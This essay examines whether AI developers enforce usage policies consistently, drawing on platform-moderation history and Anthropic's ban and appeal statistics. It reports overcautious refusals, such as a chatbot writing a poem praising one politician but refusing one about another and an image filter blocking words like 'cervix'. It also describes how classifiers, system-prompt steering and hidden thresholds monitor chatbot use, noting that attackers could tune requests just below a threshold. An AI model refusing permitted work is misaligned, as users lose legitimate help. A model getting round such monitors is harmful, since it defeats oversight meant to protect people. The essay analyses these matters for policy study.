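# Do AI developers enforce their usage policies consistently, and what does the history of platform moderation predict?

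## How AI usage policies are enforced, and what consistency means

A usage policy is the set of rules an AI developer publishes on what people may do with its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and many smaller firms have one. The rules bind users because the developer writes them into its terms of service or the model's licence. The developer may warn, suspend or ban a user who breaks them. The same company writes the rules, looks for violations, picks the penalty and hears the appeal, mostly in private, so outsiders have trouble telling whether it treats similar cases the same way. Social platforms such as Facebook and YouTube faced the same question earlier, and their record is the nearest thing to a precedent.

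### What the policies contain

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the usage policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.) Klyman listed every distinct prohibited use, 127 in all, and marked which developers named each one in near-identical words. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, and 26 prohibited harassment or abuse. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children appeared in 21 each. Far fewer policies named political content (nine), medical advice (eight), weapons (seven) or plagiarism (four).

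Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the restrictions, OpenAI's 46 and that of Writer, a smaller startup, 14. These counts measure how much each developer spelled out, not exactly how much it forbade, because policies generally included a catch-all clause against breaking the law. A short policy with such a clause could forbid much of what a long one itemised. Still, some policies did differ in what they prohibited. In an April 2024 post on the same material, Klyman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited political campaigning or lobbying, while Google and Meta had no such ban. Someone drafting campaign letters could therefore break one company's rules but not another's. Consistent enforcement concerns how each company applies its own rules, so these differences between companies are not evidence of inconsistent enforcement.

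Both of the longer policies have changed since. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, prohibits some uses for everyone and adds requirements for high-risk uses such as medical advice, lending and hiring, where a qualified person must review the model's recommendations. It applies to people who use the Claude app, businesses that build on the API (the interface through which other software calls the model) and those businesses' own users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, is terser, with many entries only a few words long, such as "real money gambling". Both companies also reserve the right to relax some rules for selected customers, OpenAI case by case and Anthropic in contracts with certain governments.

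Klyman distinguishes a usage policy, which governs the user, from a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model will produce. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite but do not stop users from generating something rude. The distinction matters when counting enforcement, because a refusal comes from the model's training or filters and does not mean that anyone has decided the user broke a rule.

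### One conversation, from refusal to appeal

Klyman reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish enough for readers to trace most of the steps in an enforcement case.

In a hypothetical case, a woman is using ChatGPT to write a thriller in which a man terrorises his neighbour, but she never mentions that it is fiction. She asks for threatening letters, uploads a photograph of a real street for atmosphere, and then asks how the man could find out when the neighbour is home alone.

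Enforcement begins with the model. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to allow neutral discussion that leaves out operational detail. So the writer might get her letters but be refused an answer to the surveillance question. She can infer little about her standing from that refusal. Anthropic says explicitly that a block in Claude "does not by itself indicate a violation".

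Automated systems also process the same messages, unseen by the user. OpenAI uses reasoning models, blocklists, hash-matching and classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories, such as threats and everything else. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude, each set to detect a particular kind of violation. Several can run at once alongside the main conversation. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the background text that tells the model how to behave. The user may get a tamer answer with no sign of why. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops the reply altogether. For some uses, Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, because some violations, such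 as an automated influence campaign, may look harmless one message at a time.

The photograph goes through hash-matching, in which software turns an uploaded image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the codes of known child sexual abuse images. A picture of a street matches none of them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes matching against material its own child safety team has flagged and against a library vetted by Thorn, a child-safety organisation. A separate Thorn classifier looks for abuse images that no library holds yet. When the team finds such material, it immediately bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that collects these reports. Hash-matching is the easiest step to apply consistently, because the same file gives the same result whoever uploads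 it. Whether a classifier flags the threatening letters depends on their wording and on the threshold the company has set.

If the classifier flags the writer's chat, OpenAI says, trained staff then assess it alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because automated systems can pick up a signal but miss the intent. The staff can find a violation, pass the case up for closer review, or dismiss it. If they found an imminent and credible risk to someone else, OpenAI would notify the police (a police referral). In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which covers all kinds of violation, OpenAI says only that staff "may review" flagged content. Perhaps a human always reads chats flagged for suspected violence and only sometimes reads the rest. The writer can't tell whether anyone read her chat.

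The user does see the penalty, if there is one. OpenAI's help page distinguishes a warning, which leaves the account open, from a temporary safety suspension and a permanent closure. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds with a warning or a blocked reply and reserves bans for "egregious behavior". It is stricter about violence. Once it finds a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately, and it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic can warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, and it needs only to suspect a violation. For businesses on the API, Anthropic ties warnings to thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account, so a firm with thousands of customers could get a warning for what some of them typed.

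OpenAI tells users to check the notice for the reason their account was closed, though on its transparency page it writes only that it "may notify" them. The writer can follow the appeal link in the email and explain about the thriller. OpenAI promises to reverse the action if her appeal succeeds, but warns that a review doesn't guarantee she will get the account back. A banned Claude user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Those appeals go to Anthropic's Safeguards team, which also enforces the policy, and in late 2026 Anthropic said replies were taking longer than normal.

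If OpenAI closes the novelist's account, that is a wrongful ban, or false positive, because the account had not broken the rules. If a real stalker types the same messages and no classifier flags them, or a reviewer clears them, that is a missed violation, or false negative. Lowering a given classifier's threshold for flagging catches more stalkers but also more novelists. A wrongly banned user knows about the ban and can complain to the company or to a newspaper. A missed violation produces no notice or appeal, and it usually stays hidden unless somebody gets hurt. The cases that reach the public are therefore a poor sample of the errors that occur.

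Moderating public posts is a different job from policing the use of a tool. A post on Facebook has an audience, so strangers can report it, researchers can collect similar posts and check which stayed up, and the platform can remove the post without acting against the account. A private chat has no audience, and OpenAI writes that most enforcement actions "happen directly between OpenAI and the user". Often there is nothing to take down, because the harm happens later and elsewhere, for example when someone delivers a letter written in the chat, and reviewers have to guess the user's purpose. However, the developer's own model writes half of the exchange and can decline to write it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), filed under the EU's law on online services, reflects these differences. It says that only some parts of Claude.ai fall under that law and that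 the company found the official reporting templates "not always suitable" for such a service. The two jobs do overlap, because OpenAI also runs shared chat links, a store of custom chatbots and user forums, where it hides and removes content much as a platform does.

### Rules that leave room for judgment

Some rules need little interpretation. Anthropic forbids banned users to return through another account, and a reviewer who has the facts can tell whether someone did. Other rules require more judgment. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, Anthropic announced that it would address abusive behaviour toward its models, and since 12 November users may not engage in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them. A reviewer has to decide what counts as "sustained", which could mean ten messages or a month of them, and whether the user had a purpose,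 since the rule covers only "needless" abuse.

Anthropic has narrowed this rule a little. In CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company says it has in mind extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose", and exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing. But these clarifications are not in the rule itself, and reviewers may differ on whether a purpose is discernible. If the thriller writer has Claude play a captive for forty messages, whether a reviewer sees a dark creative theme or purposeless cruelty depends on how much they know about the book.

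The policy also leaves the penalty open. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the main response on Claude.ai and Claude Code is still for Claude to end the conversation, and the user can then start a new one. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the wording does not mention bans. However, the general enforcement clause at the top of the policy applies to every rule below it, and it includes termination. The policy would therefore allow two users who behaved identically to receive different penalties, one losing a conversation and the other an account. A numerical limit, such as twenty insults a day, would be easier to apply consistently but worse at identifying the conduct that concerns Anthropic.

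### Four tests of consistency

Consistent enforcement means treating like cases alike across users and over time, regardless of who is involved or whether the case is public. Splitting this into four tests is useful because they require different evidence and a company can pass one while failing another.

1. The company treats like users alike.
2. Its decisions match the written rule.
3. Its practice changes only when the rule does.
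4. Publicity makes no difference to the outcome.

Whether two users' cases are alike depends on which facts count. In its report for 2024 under the EU law, OpenAI says it chooses an action based on the service, the law or policy at issue, the severity of the violation and the user's track record. It can therefore consistently warn a first offender and ban a repeat offender for the same message. The list doesn't include fame, language or how much the customer pays, so treating users differently on any of those grounds would be inconsistent. Checking for this would require comparing cases that match on the listed factors but differ on the others, which in practice means having access to the company's files.

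Checking whether decisions match the written rule is a weak test of consistency when the rule is broad. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", and hardly any ban would clearly fall outside that. The test is more useful when the company knows about conduct that its rules plainly forbid and doesn't act on it.

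OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes to its policies going back to February 2021, so outsiders can compare changes in enforcement with changes in the rules. In November 2022, for instance, OpenAI recorded that developers no longer had to register their applications and that it would instead monitor for violations both automatically and manually. But much of what decides a case is not recorded in such a log. Anthropic's older statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes automated actions that depend on thresholds the company will "continually refine", and OpenAI also keeps revising its detection methods and its criteria for escalating a case.

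The test is fairer if it separates finding violations from judging them, because a literal reading would fail every developer that improves its classifiers. A company has changed how it judges violations if it starts banning people for a kind of chat it used to dismiss, but not if it catches more stalkers because its detection improved. Ban totals rise in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which happened. A policy's wording can also change while the rule stays the same. Anthropic presents most of its October 2026 revisions as clarifications, and notes that it already prohibited the networks of fake accounts that now have their own section.

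Enforcement is called reactive when it fails the publicity test, meaning that the company acts because a case became public or drew official pressure, even though it could have acted earlier. The hardest part to establish is that the company could have acted earlier. A news story often contains facts the company did not have, and a company is not at fault for acting on new facts. Developers ask outsiders to report misuse because outsiders may have such facts. Showing that enforcement was reactive requires evidence that the company already had the relevant facts, such as an old flag in its logs or an earlier complaint, and did nothing until the case drew attention. Without that evidence, one needs to check whether similar cases that stayed private got the same response.

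### Consistent and wrong, accurate and unequal

Consistency also differs from accuracy. In the thriller example, suppose that 10,000 novelists use a chatbot to write threats for fictional characters, which the developer's rules allow, and that 9,000 write in English and 1,000 in Portuguese.

One developer's classifier treats every written threat as a real one, so the developer bans all 10,000 novelists. It has treated famous and obscure novelists alike, its decisions were the same last year, and a newspaper story would not have changed them. The developer therefore passes three of the tests and fails only the one that compares decisions with the written rule, which makes all 10,000 bans wrongful. It could pass that test too by rewriting the rule to forbid fictional threats. The bans would then no longer be wrongful in the sense used here, and the novelists' complaint would be about the rule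 rather than its enforcement.

A second developer does far better on average. It wrongly bans 90 of the novelists who write in English and 110 of those who write in Portuguese. That is 200 errors in 10,000, so it handles 98% of the novelists correctly. But its error rate is 1% for novelists writing in English and 11% for those writing in Portuguese. If it published only the overall figure, readers could not see this difference.

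Now suppose it closes the gap and wrongly bans 180 English writers and 20 Portuguese ones, 2% of each group. The total is still 200. Even so, two novelists with nearly identical chats can be treated differently, because one chat scored just above the classifier's threshold and the other just below it, or because two reviewers read the same letter differently. Equal error rates between groups are easier to measure than consistent treatment of similar individuals, and they can hide a good deal of chance.

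## Three views of what platform history predicts

People who have run or studied platform moderation draw different lessons from it for AI. Some expect AI developers to repeat the platforms' record, enforcing loosely until a scandal forces them to do better. Others think the comparison misleads because a chatbot company controls much more of its product than Facebook does. Some legal scholars and writers object to using consistency as the standard. They argue that a company that decides millions of cases will always get some wrong, so outsiders should judge the system that produces the decisions.

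### Why AI developers might repeat the pattern

Ananny and Gillespie's 2016 paper *Public Platforms* describes a cycle of "shocks and exceptions". An incident or a press exposé shows users something unacceptable about how a platform normally works. The people harmed, or journalists on their behalf, protest. Often the protest fades or the company defuses it with an apology. If critics press hard enough, the company makes an exception to its usual practice in certain circumstances but otherwise carries on as before.

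Their main example is Uber, whose algorithm raised fares when demand rose. After Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in October 2012, many fares reportedly more than doubled, and customers complained of price gouging. Uber stopped the increases and promised drivers double pay, which reportedly cost it $100,000 before the offer ended a day later. New York's attorney general investigated, and in July 2014 Uber agreed to cap fares during emergencies. It extended the cap across the United States but not abroad. That December, people leaving the area of a hostage siege in Sydney faced fares of up to four times the usual rate, and Uber again backed down, issuing refunds and apologizing.

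Ananny and Gillespie conclude that such exceptions change little, because the company sets their terms and can quietly undo them later. Arguing over an emergency cap on Uber's surge pricing also assumes that surge pricing is acceptable the rest of the time. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to ban one notorious user without changing the staffing and thresholds that let the case through. But the Uber case concerns prices, and the paper lists moderation episodes, such as beheading videos and the harassment of women on Twitter, without tracing what the companies did after each one. It therefore offers more a hypothesis about enforcement than a finding.

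The main reason to expect the same of AI developers is their incentives. Reviewers cost money and bans lose customers, whether or not anyone outside is watching. The benefit of enforcement is mainly that it prevents harm, for which a company gets little credit, and a failure that nobody hears about does the company almost no damage. A company that follows these incentives will spend on enforcement after bad press and cut back in between.

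Privacy makes chatbots harder to audit from outside, according to *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026). Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, points out that auditors might have to ask users to donate their conversations. Social media platforms also took back access they had given voluntarily. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising in 2021, and Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023. Belli sees AI companies in a similar position now, since even the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on the companies' own assessments and disclosures.

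Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, also argue that scandals forced the platforms to take safety more seriously, and they call AI content policies "paper-thin". Meta's use policy for its AI was just over three pages long, while its social media standards were roughly 80. Both writers sit on the Oversight Board, the body Meta created to review its content decisions, so they have a stake in the case for outside oversight. Page counts, like Klyman's counts of restrictions, are weak evidence of how much a policy forbids.

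A bigger problem is that it is hard to tell whether publicity caused a company to act. Someone who studies only scandals will see only the actions that follow scandals. Ananny and Gillespie themselves warn that platforms constantly adjust in response to complaints, and that the public sees only the shocks a company failed to anticipate. A developer may have closed many similar accounts before the one that made the newspaper. People who expect the pattern to repeat can answer that the developer holds its enforcement records and could publish them. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what the records contain.

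Outside pressure can push platforms towards looser enforcement as well as stricter. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, a research group, recalls Senator Ted Cruz berating Twitter's chief executive for moderating too much around the 2020 election, and President Biden accusing platforms of "killing people" by allowing Covid misinformation. If AI developers follow the platforms, their enforcement should swing in both directions. The group also lists advertising boycotts as a source of pressure. Boycotts have less force against a company that relies on subscriptions, although OpenAI now shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users.

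### Whether AI services are different enough

Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, placed chatbots somewhere between Facebook and Google Docs in a guest lecture (recorded in Yang and Crosier Samuel's *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 5 Content Policies*). People expect Facebook to moderate what they share, but they don't expect Google Docs to stop them from typing something harmful. A chat feels as private as a document, but the company's model writes part of it.

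That gives a developer powers that no platform had. Gillespie explains in Logic that platforms have far too much content for moderators to examine each post before it appears. An AI developer can run classifiers on an exchange as it happens, and a refusal prevents some violations that a platform could only have removed afterwards. On this account, developers also have less reason to play favourites, because a chatbot user has no audience. A popular rule-breaker on a social platform brings in viewers and advertising, whereas someone using a chatbot to write threats brings in one subscription at most.

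Seeing the whole conversation helps AI developers less than it might seem to. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, says platforms first tried to judge posts by their words and images, but users got round the classifiers by misspelling slurs or putting text inside pictures. Moderators then turned to behaviour. A misinformation classifier, for example, might give little weight to what a post said and track how fast people reshared it. Most of those signals disappear when one person talks to one model. Developers can still look for coordination between accounts, and OpenAI says it looks for warning signs across a user's conversations, but developers depend far more than platforms do on the content itself.

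Modern models read content much better than the old classifiers did. Reslan told the class that reasoning models excel at applying detailed guidelines consistently, while people struggle to remember a long policy. This is probably the best reason to expect AI developers to do better than platforms did, though platforms can use the same models. However, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes moderation as community governance as well as the application of written rules, and warns that handing it to models could take away a community's influence over the rules and its means of recourse. Most chatbot users have no such community, so automation takes less from them, but they also have no moderators of their own to argue with.

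Models can also be inconsistent in what they refuse. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, reports that ChatGPT would write a positive poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He also describes how the image generator Midjourney blocked prompts containing any of a list of words about the reproductive system, such as "cervix". That list was consistent but clearly too broad. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, analyzed the moderation policies of 14 generative AI tools and studied users' experiences with moderation. In its summary of that work, the University of Chicago warns of overly strict filters and inconsistent enforcement. Moving the decision from a reviewer to the model therefore changes where inconsistency arises but doesn't remove it.

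Chatbot conversations also have no audience to report what the classifiers miss. Social platforms had the same problem in private groups. The law scholar Evelyn Douek told Hendrix (2022), on the podcast *The Sunday Show*, that some of the planning for the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 took place in private groups whose members were happy to break the rules. Relying on those members to flag one another was never going to work. Private groups are therefore a closer precedent for chatbots than the public feed. A user who wants help with a crime has even less reason to report the conversation. Friends or victims may come forward later, but usually only if they learn that a chatbot was involved.

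Selling access to businesses weakens the difference further. When a company builds an app on a developer's API, the company holds the account, and the person typing is the company's customer. The developer may see the messages without knowing who sent them or what the company has told its users they may do. Banning the account could cut off thousands of people who did nothing wrong, and would lose the developer far more revenue than closing one personal subscription. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, has urged developers to enforce all their existing policies on API customers and to disclose more about how they do it. App makers can add their own safeguards, as Gahntz notes Snapchat did for its chatbot, but then two people using the same model for the same purpose may face different enforcement. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer can't see the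 exchange at all.

Legal liability might do more to break the pattern than these technical differences. Section 230, a US law, generally shields platforms from claims over what their users post. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely expect chatbots to get no similar protection. If so, a failure could cost a developer a great deal even if newspapers never report it, though how much is unclear. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide. A federal judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but the parties settled in early 2026, before higher courts could consider the question. Liability would also give developers more reason to prevent harm than to avoid wrongful bans. The family of someone a user hurt can sue for a large sum, while a novelist who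 loses her account has little to sue for, so a developer afraid of lawsuits might ban more people.

### Judging the system instead of the case

Masnick (2019), who runs the blog Techdirt, argues in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* that nobody can moderate content well at scale. He gives three reasons. First, people whose posts are removed will nearly always disagree with the decision. Second, many decisions depend on context, which general rules leave little room for. When he asked a conference of moderation specialists to decide eight cases, they did not agree unanimously on any of them. Third, even a low error rate produces many mistakes at scale. Facebook users were uploading 350 million photographs a day, so a company that judged 99.9% of them acceptably would still make 350,000 mistakes daily.

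A journalist could easily find some of those mistakes and ask why Facebook had missed them. But a company that was right 99% of the time would make 3.5 million mistakes a day. A reporter looking for fifty examples would find them at either company, so readers couldn't tell from the examples which one made ten times fewer mistakes.

Masnick did not formalise his "theorem", and says it is no excuse for doing nothing. The theorem is also weaker evidence about consistency than about accuracy, because making a large number of moderation decisions guarantees many errors but doesn't determine who is affected by them.

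Since moderation will always involve error, Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, asks what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error a company should prefer. Early in the pandemic, for example, Facebook tried to block advertisements for masks and also took down posts by volunteers who were sewing them. It could have spared the volunteers by letting more sellers through, including sellers of counterfeits.

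AI developers face the same choice, and it is harder when violations are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and one in a thousand users is planning violence. A classifier that is right 99% of the time about both groups will flag 99,000 of the 100,000 dangerous users and 999,000 innocent ones, so about ten in every eleven flags are wrong. If the developer bans everyone flagged, it applies one rule to all of them but wrongly bans nearly a million people. If it sends the flags to reviewers, the results depend on how many reviewers it hires and how much time they have for each flag, both of which it decides before any particular user writes anything.

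*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) is about those earlier decisions. Douek criticises the common picture of moderation as a kind of court, in which moderators apply rules to one post at a time and users appeal. Lawmakers who hold that picture give users notices, explanations and appeals. Douek wants them to regulate the choices made before any individual case arises. In the interview with Hendrix, she proposes separating the staff who enforce the rules from those with other incentives. Reporting on Facebook had shown lobbyists and growth teams interfering in moderators' decisions. An appeal might correct one such decision months later, but a barrier between the teams could prevent many. She also favours published plans, risk assessments and audits.

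Appeals can also distort a company's view of its errors. One Oversight Board report showed twenty times as many appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. People care more about their own posts, and Douek sees no reason to think that Facebook wrongly removed posts twenty times as often as it wrongly left them up. With private chats, almost all appeals would come from people contesting action against themselves, because missed violations usually stay hidden.

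Klonick (2023), another law professor, replies in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that Douek has set up a false choice. She says scholars had long described moderation as a complex system, and that individual decisions are part of any such system. She fears that treating those decisions as a distraction would endanger transparency and procedural rights that advocates fought hard to win. She also objects to Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation. Douek does leave some room for single cases, since she says an error can be an early sign of systemic failure, though not proof of it.

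Klonick's objection seems stronger for AI services than for social platforms. Part of Douek's case against lengthy appeals is that few people care about a Facebook post six months later. An account ban still matters after six months if the person used the account for work, and a mistaken police referral could matter for much longer. The systems approach also depends on error rates, which only the developer can measure for private chats. If outsiders give up on individual cases before they can see those rates, they may have no way to check either one.

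### The case for secrecy and discretion

Companies have a good reason for keeping some of this hidden. If a developer published the exact threshold at which its classifier flags a request for malware, an attacker could rewrite the request until it scored just below. The coded language that platform users invented to avoid moderation changed weekly, according to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, even though those users had to work out the rules by trial and error. Explaining a ban to just one user can also help the next attempt, because the thriller writer needs to know which message caused the trouble, but the same information would show a stalker what to leave out.

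A separate argument for discretion is that strict rules can miss dangerous people. OpenAI keeps its criteria for police referrals flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a conversation. A rule that required all three would be easy to apply evenly but would miss such users. Lawfare's *Content Moderation's Legalism Problem* (2023) accepts that platforms should do better than "trust us, we know it when we see it", but calls the demand for firmer standards "a double-edged sword".

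Platforms used to keep far more secret than this reasoning justifies. Techdirt's *It's Time to Talk About Internet Companies' Content Moderation Operations* (2018) complained that the public knew little about who moderation workers were or how companies trained them, even though Facebook was about to have 20,000 people working on safety and security. Publishing that information would have helped few spammers. Likewise, an AI developer can hide its detection signals and still publish how many bans it reversed, or how often two reviewers disagreed about the same chat. It can also show an auditor material that would be dangerous to publish. This kind of inspection matters most when the criteria are flexible, because outsiders can't tell a sensible exception from favouritism without seeing the reasons.

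### Questions that divide the views

The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts, starting with how consistently developers enforce their policies now. If developers' control over their models makes as much difference as its defenders claim, the same request should get much the same response no matter who sends it. Outsiders can test this for refusals by sending the same request from different accounts, but for bans they depend largely on the developers' own figures. Anyone persuaded by Douek will want those figures to include error rates for different groups and kinds of violation.

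Ananny and Gillespie's cycle predicts that a developer will enforce its policies in reaction to publicity and barely change its practice outside the publicised case. But a news story might expose a bad threshold that the developer already knew about, and the developer might then correct it for everyone. Enforcement would still be reactive, but the developer would treat later users more evenly than before.

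People who agree that developers need outside checks still disagree about which ones. Belli wants laws that guarantee access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for platforms. Klonick defends transparency and users' procedural rights. Douek has read many transparency reports and says they left her "none the wiser" about how well Facebook enforces its rules. She also knows of no evidence that longer appeals make decisions more accurate. Platforms have already tried some version of most of these checks. The results are relevant to AI even if chatbots differ from social media in all the ways described above, because a wrongly banned user of either needs someone to find and reverse the mistake.

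## What developers' figures show about bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes counts of its bans, the appeals against them and the bans it reversed every six months on its Transparency Hub web page. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, the first period covered (Anthropic, 2025). The total fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then rose to 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

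| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic gives only counts, so the appeal rate here is calculated as appeals divided by bans, and the overturn rate as overturned bans divided by appeals. Between the last two periods, the appeal rate barely changed, but the overturn rate more than tripled, and the number of successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic rounds its counts, but the latest overturn rate must still be between 10.4% and 10.7%.

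Delays in deciding appeals could also distort the comparison slightly. Anthropic does not say whether the 42,000 reversals all came from the 398,000 appeals of the same six months or partly from older ones. At the late-2025 rate, 398,000 appeals would have produced about 13,000 reversals. For older appeals to supply the other 29,000, Anthropic would have had to carry over more than half of its appeals from late 2025 and grant every one. Appeals still unanswered at the end of June would instead make the reversal rate look too low. If 100,000 of the new appeals were still waiting, for example, Anthropic would have reversed 14% of the rest.

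### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

Around 11 million of the 11.4 million bans were not appealed, and the figures do not show whether those bans were right. The overturn rate of 10.6% therefore does not mean that 10.6% of all bans were wrong.

Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans in early 2026. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, those were the only wrongful bans, or 0.4% of the total. If Anthropic was wrong as often about users who didn't appeal as about those who did, the 10.6% reversal rate on appeals would apply to all bans, and about 1.2 million would be wrongful.

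Neither assumption is likely to be true. Someone who has done nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a spammer who can open another account, which suggests a number below 1.2 million. But many innocent people won't appeal. Someone who loses a free account can quickly switch to another chatbot, and some may not realise they have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. So the true number is probably well above 42,000.

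The estimate depends heavily on how many times more likely a wrongly banned user is to appeal than a rightly banned one, a ratio written here as *k*. If we assume for now that reviewers make no mistakes, 42,000 appeals came from wrongly banned users and 356,000 from rightly banned ones. Dividing 42,000 by 356,000 gives 0.118, and dividing that by *k* gives the ratio of wrongful to rightful bans among everyone Anthropic banned. If *k* is 5, that ratio is about 0.024, so 2.3% of all bans, or about 260,000, were wrongful.

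Reviewers do make mistakes, though. They may uphold a wrongful ban, or they may reverse a correct one, whether by error or because they decide to give a rule-breaker a second chance. Let *w* be the share of appeals that concern a wrongful ban, *s* the share of those wrongful bans that reviewers reverse, and *f* the share of correct bans that they reverse as well. Then:

overturn rate = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

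Anthropic's counts give the overturn rate but none of the three quantities on the right. If reviewers recognise only half of the wrongful bans that reach them and never reverse a correct one, 84,000 of the appealed bans were wrongful, twice the 42,000 reversed. If they recognise every wrongful ban but also reverse 5% of the correct ones, only about 23,000 of the reversals corrected a mistake, so even 42,000 is not a firm minimum for the number of wrongful bans.

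| Assumptions for January–June 2026 | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrongly banned user appealed; reviewers made no mistakes | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| Wrongly banned users were ten times as likely to appeal; no reviewer mistakes | 130,000 | 1.2% |
| Five times as likely; no reviewer mistakes | 260,000 | 2.3% |
| Equally likely; reviewers also reversed 5% of correct bans | 670,000 | 5.8% |
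| Equally likely; no reviewer mistakes | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| Equally likely; reviewers recognised half of wrongful bans | 2.4 million | 21% |

The growth in wrongful bans is better established than their number. If users were as willing to appeal in early 2026 as in late 2025, and reviewers recognised the same share of wrongful bans and reversed no correct ones, wrongful bans rose about 25-fold. This estimate holds for every row of the table except the one in which reviewers also reversed 5% of correct bans. Reviewers can't have been that lenient in late 2025, when they granted only 3.3% of all appeals. These are big assumptions, though. For instance, Anthropic might have told its reviewers to be more generous, in which case it would have reversed more bans without having made more mistakes.

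A single incident could also have produced the whole rise in the overturn rate. Suppose a faulty detection rule wrongly banned 30,000 people who relied on Claude for work, and all of them appealed and won. Without those appeals, Anthropic would have reversed 12,000 of 368,000, or 3.3%, the same rate as in the previous half-year. Applying 10.6% to the users who didn't appeal would then greatly overstate the number of wrongful bans, because none of those users would have been part of the incident. Applying 3.3% to them instead and adding the 30,000 gives about 400,000 wrongful bans. Anthropic's figures neither indicate that such an incident took place nor rule it out.

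These percentages are all shares of bans, not of users. Calculating an innocent user's risk of losing an account would also require the number of innocent users, and the Transparency Hub does not give the number of accounts. If a company with 20 million users and one with 500 million reported identical numbers of bans and appeals, an innocent user would face a far greater risk at the smaller company.

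An overall rate can also hide a gap between groups, as with the novelists writing in English and Portuguese. If reviewers granted 5% of 300,000 appeals in English and nearly 28% of 98,000 in other languages, they would still have granted 42,000 in total. That gap would suggest that Anthropic's classifiers misjudge other languages much more often, or that its reviewers are stricter with English speakers. Anthropic could check this with figures it presumably already has, since each appeal belongs to an account with a country and a language setting.

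The half-yearly figures don't include a review of randomly selected bans, which would answer most of these questions. The company could draw 1,000 bans at random, including ones that nobody appealed, and have them examined by reviewers who don't know the original decision. If the reviewers found 30 mistakes, the company could estimate that 3% of its bans were wrong, with a margin of about one percentage point either way. For 11.4 million bans, that would mean between 230,000 and 460,000 wrongful ones, which is still a wide range but far narrower than the table's.

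Missed violations are harder to sample because they are rare among ordinary accounts. If one account in a thousand breaks a serious rule undetected, a random sample of 1,000 accounts will contain about one violator, and reviewers would have to read the private chats of about 999 innocent people to find that account. A company can find more violations by sampling chats that scored just below a classifier's threshold, but it will then learn little about violations that the classifier doesn't recognise at all.

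### What Anthropic counts as a ban

In its reports on late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy. Starting with its report on late 2025, it has also cited its consumer and commercial terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. A student who uses Claude for homework in an unsupported country breaks the regional policy without misusing the model, so the 11.4 million is not a count of people who tried to do something harmful.

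Anthropic does not break the total down by rule. It may have included regional bans from the start and only mentioned them later, so it isn't clear whether the early and later totals measure the same thing. But the new wording alone can't explain the jump, because Anthropic introduced it one report earlier, when the total was 1.45 million.

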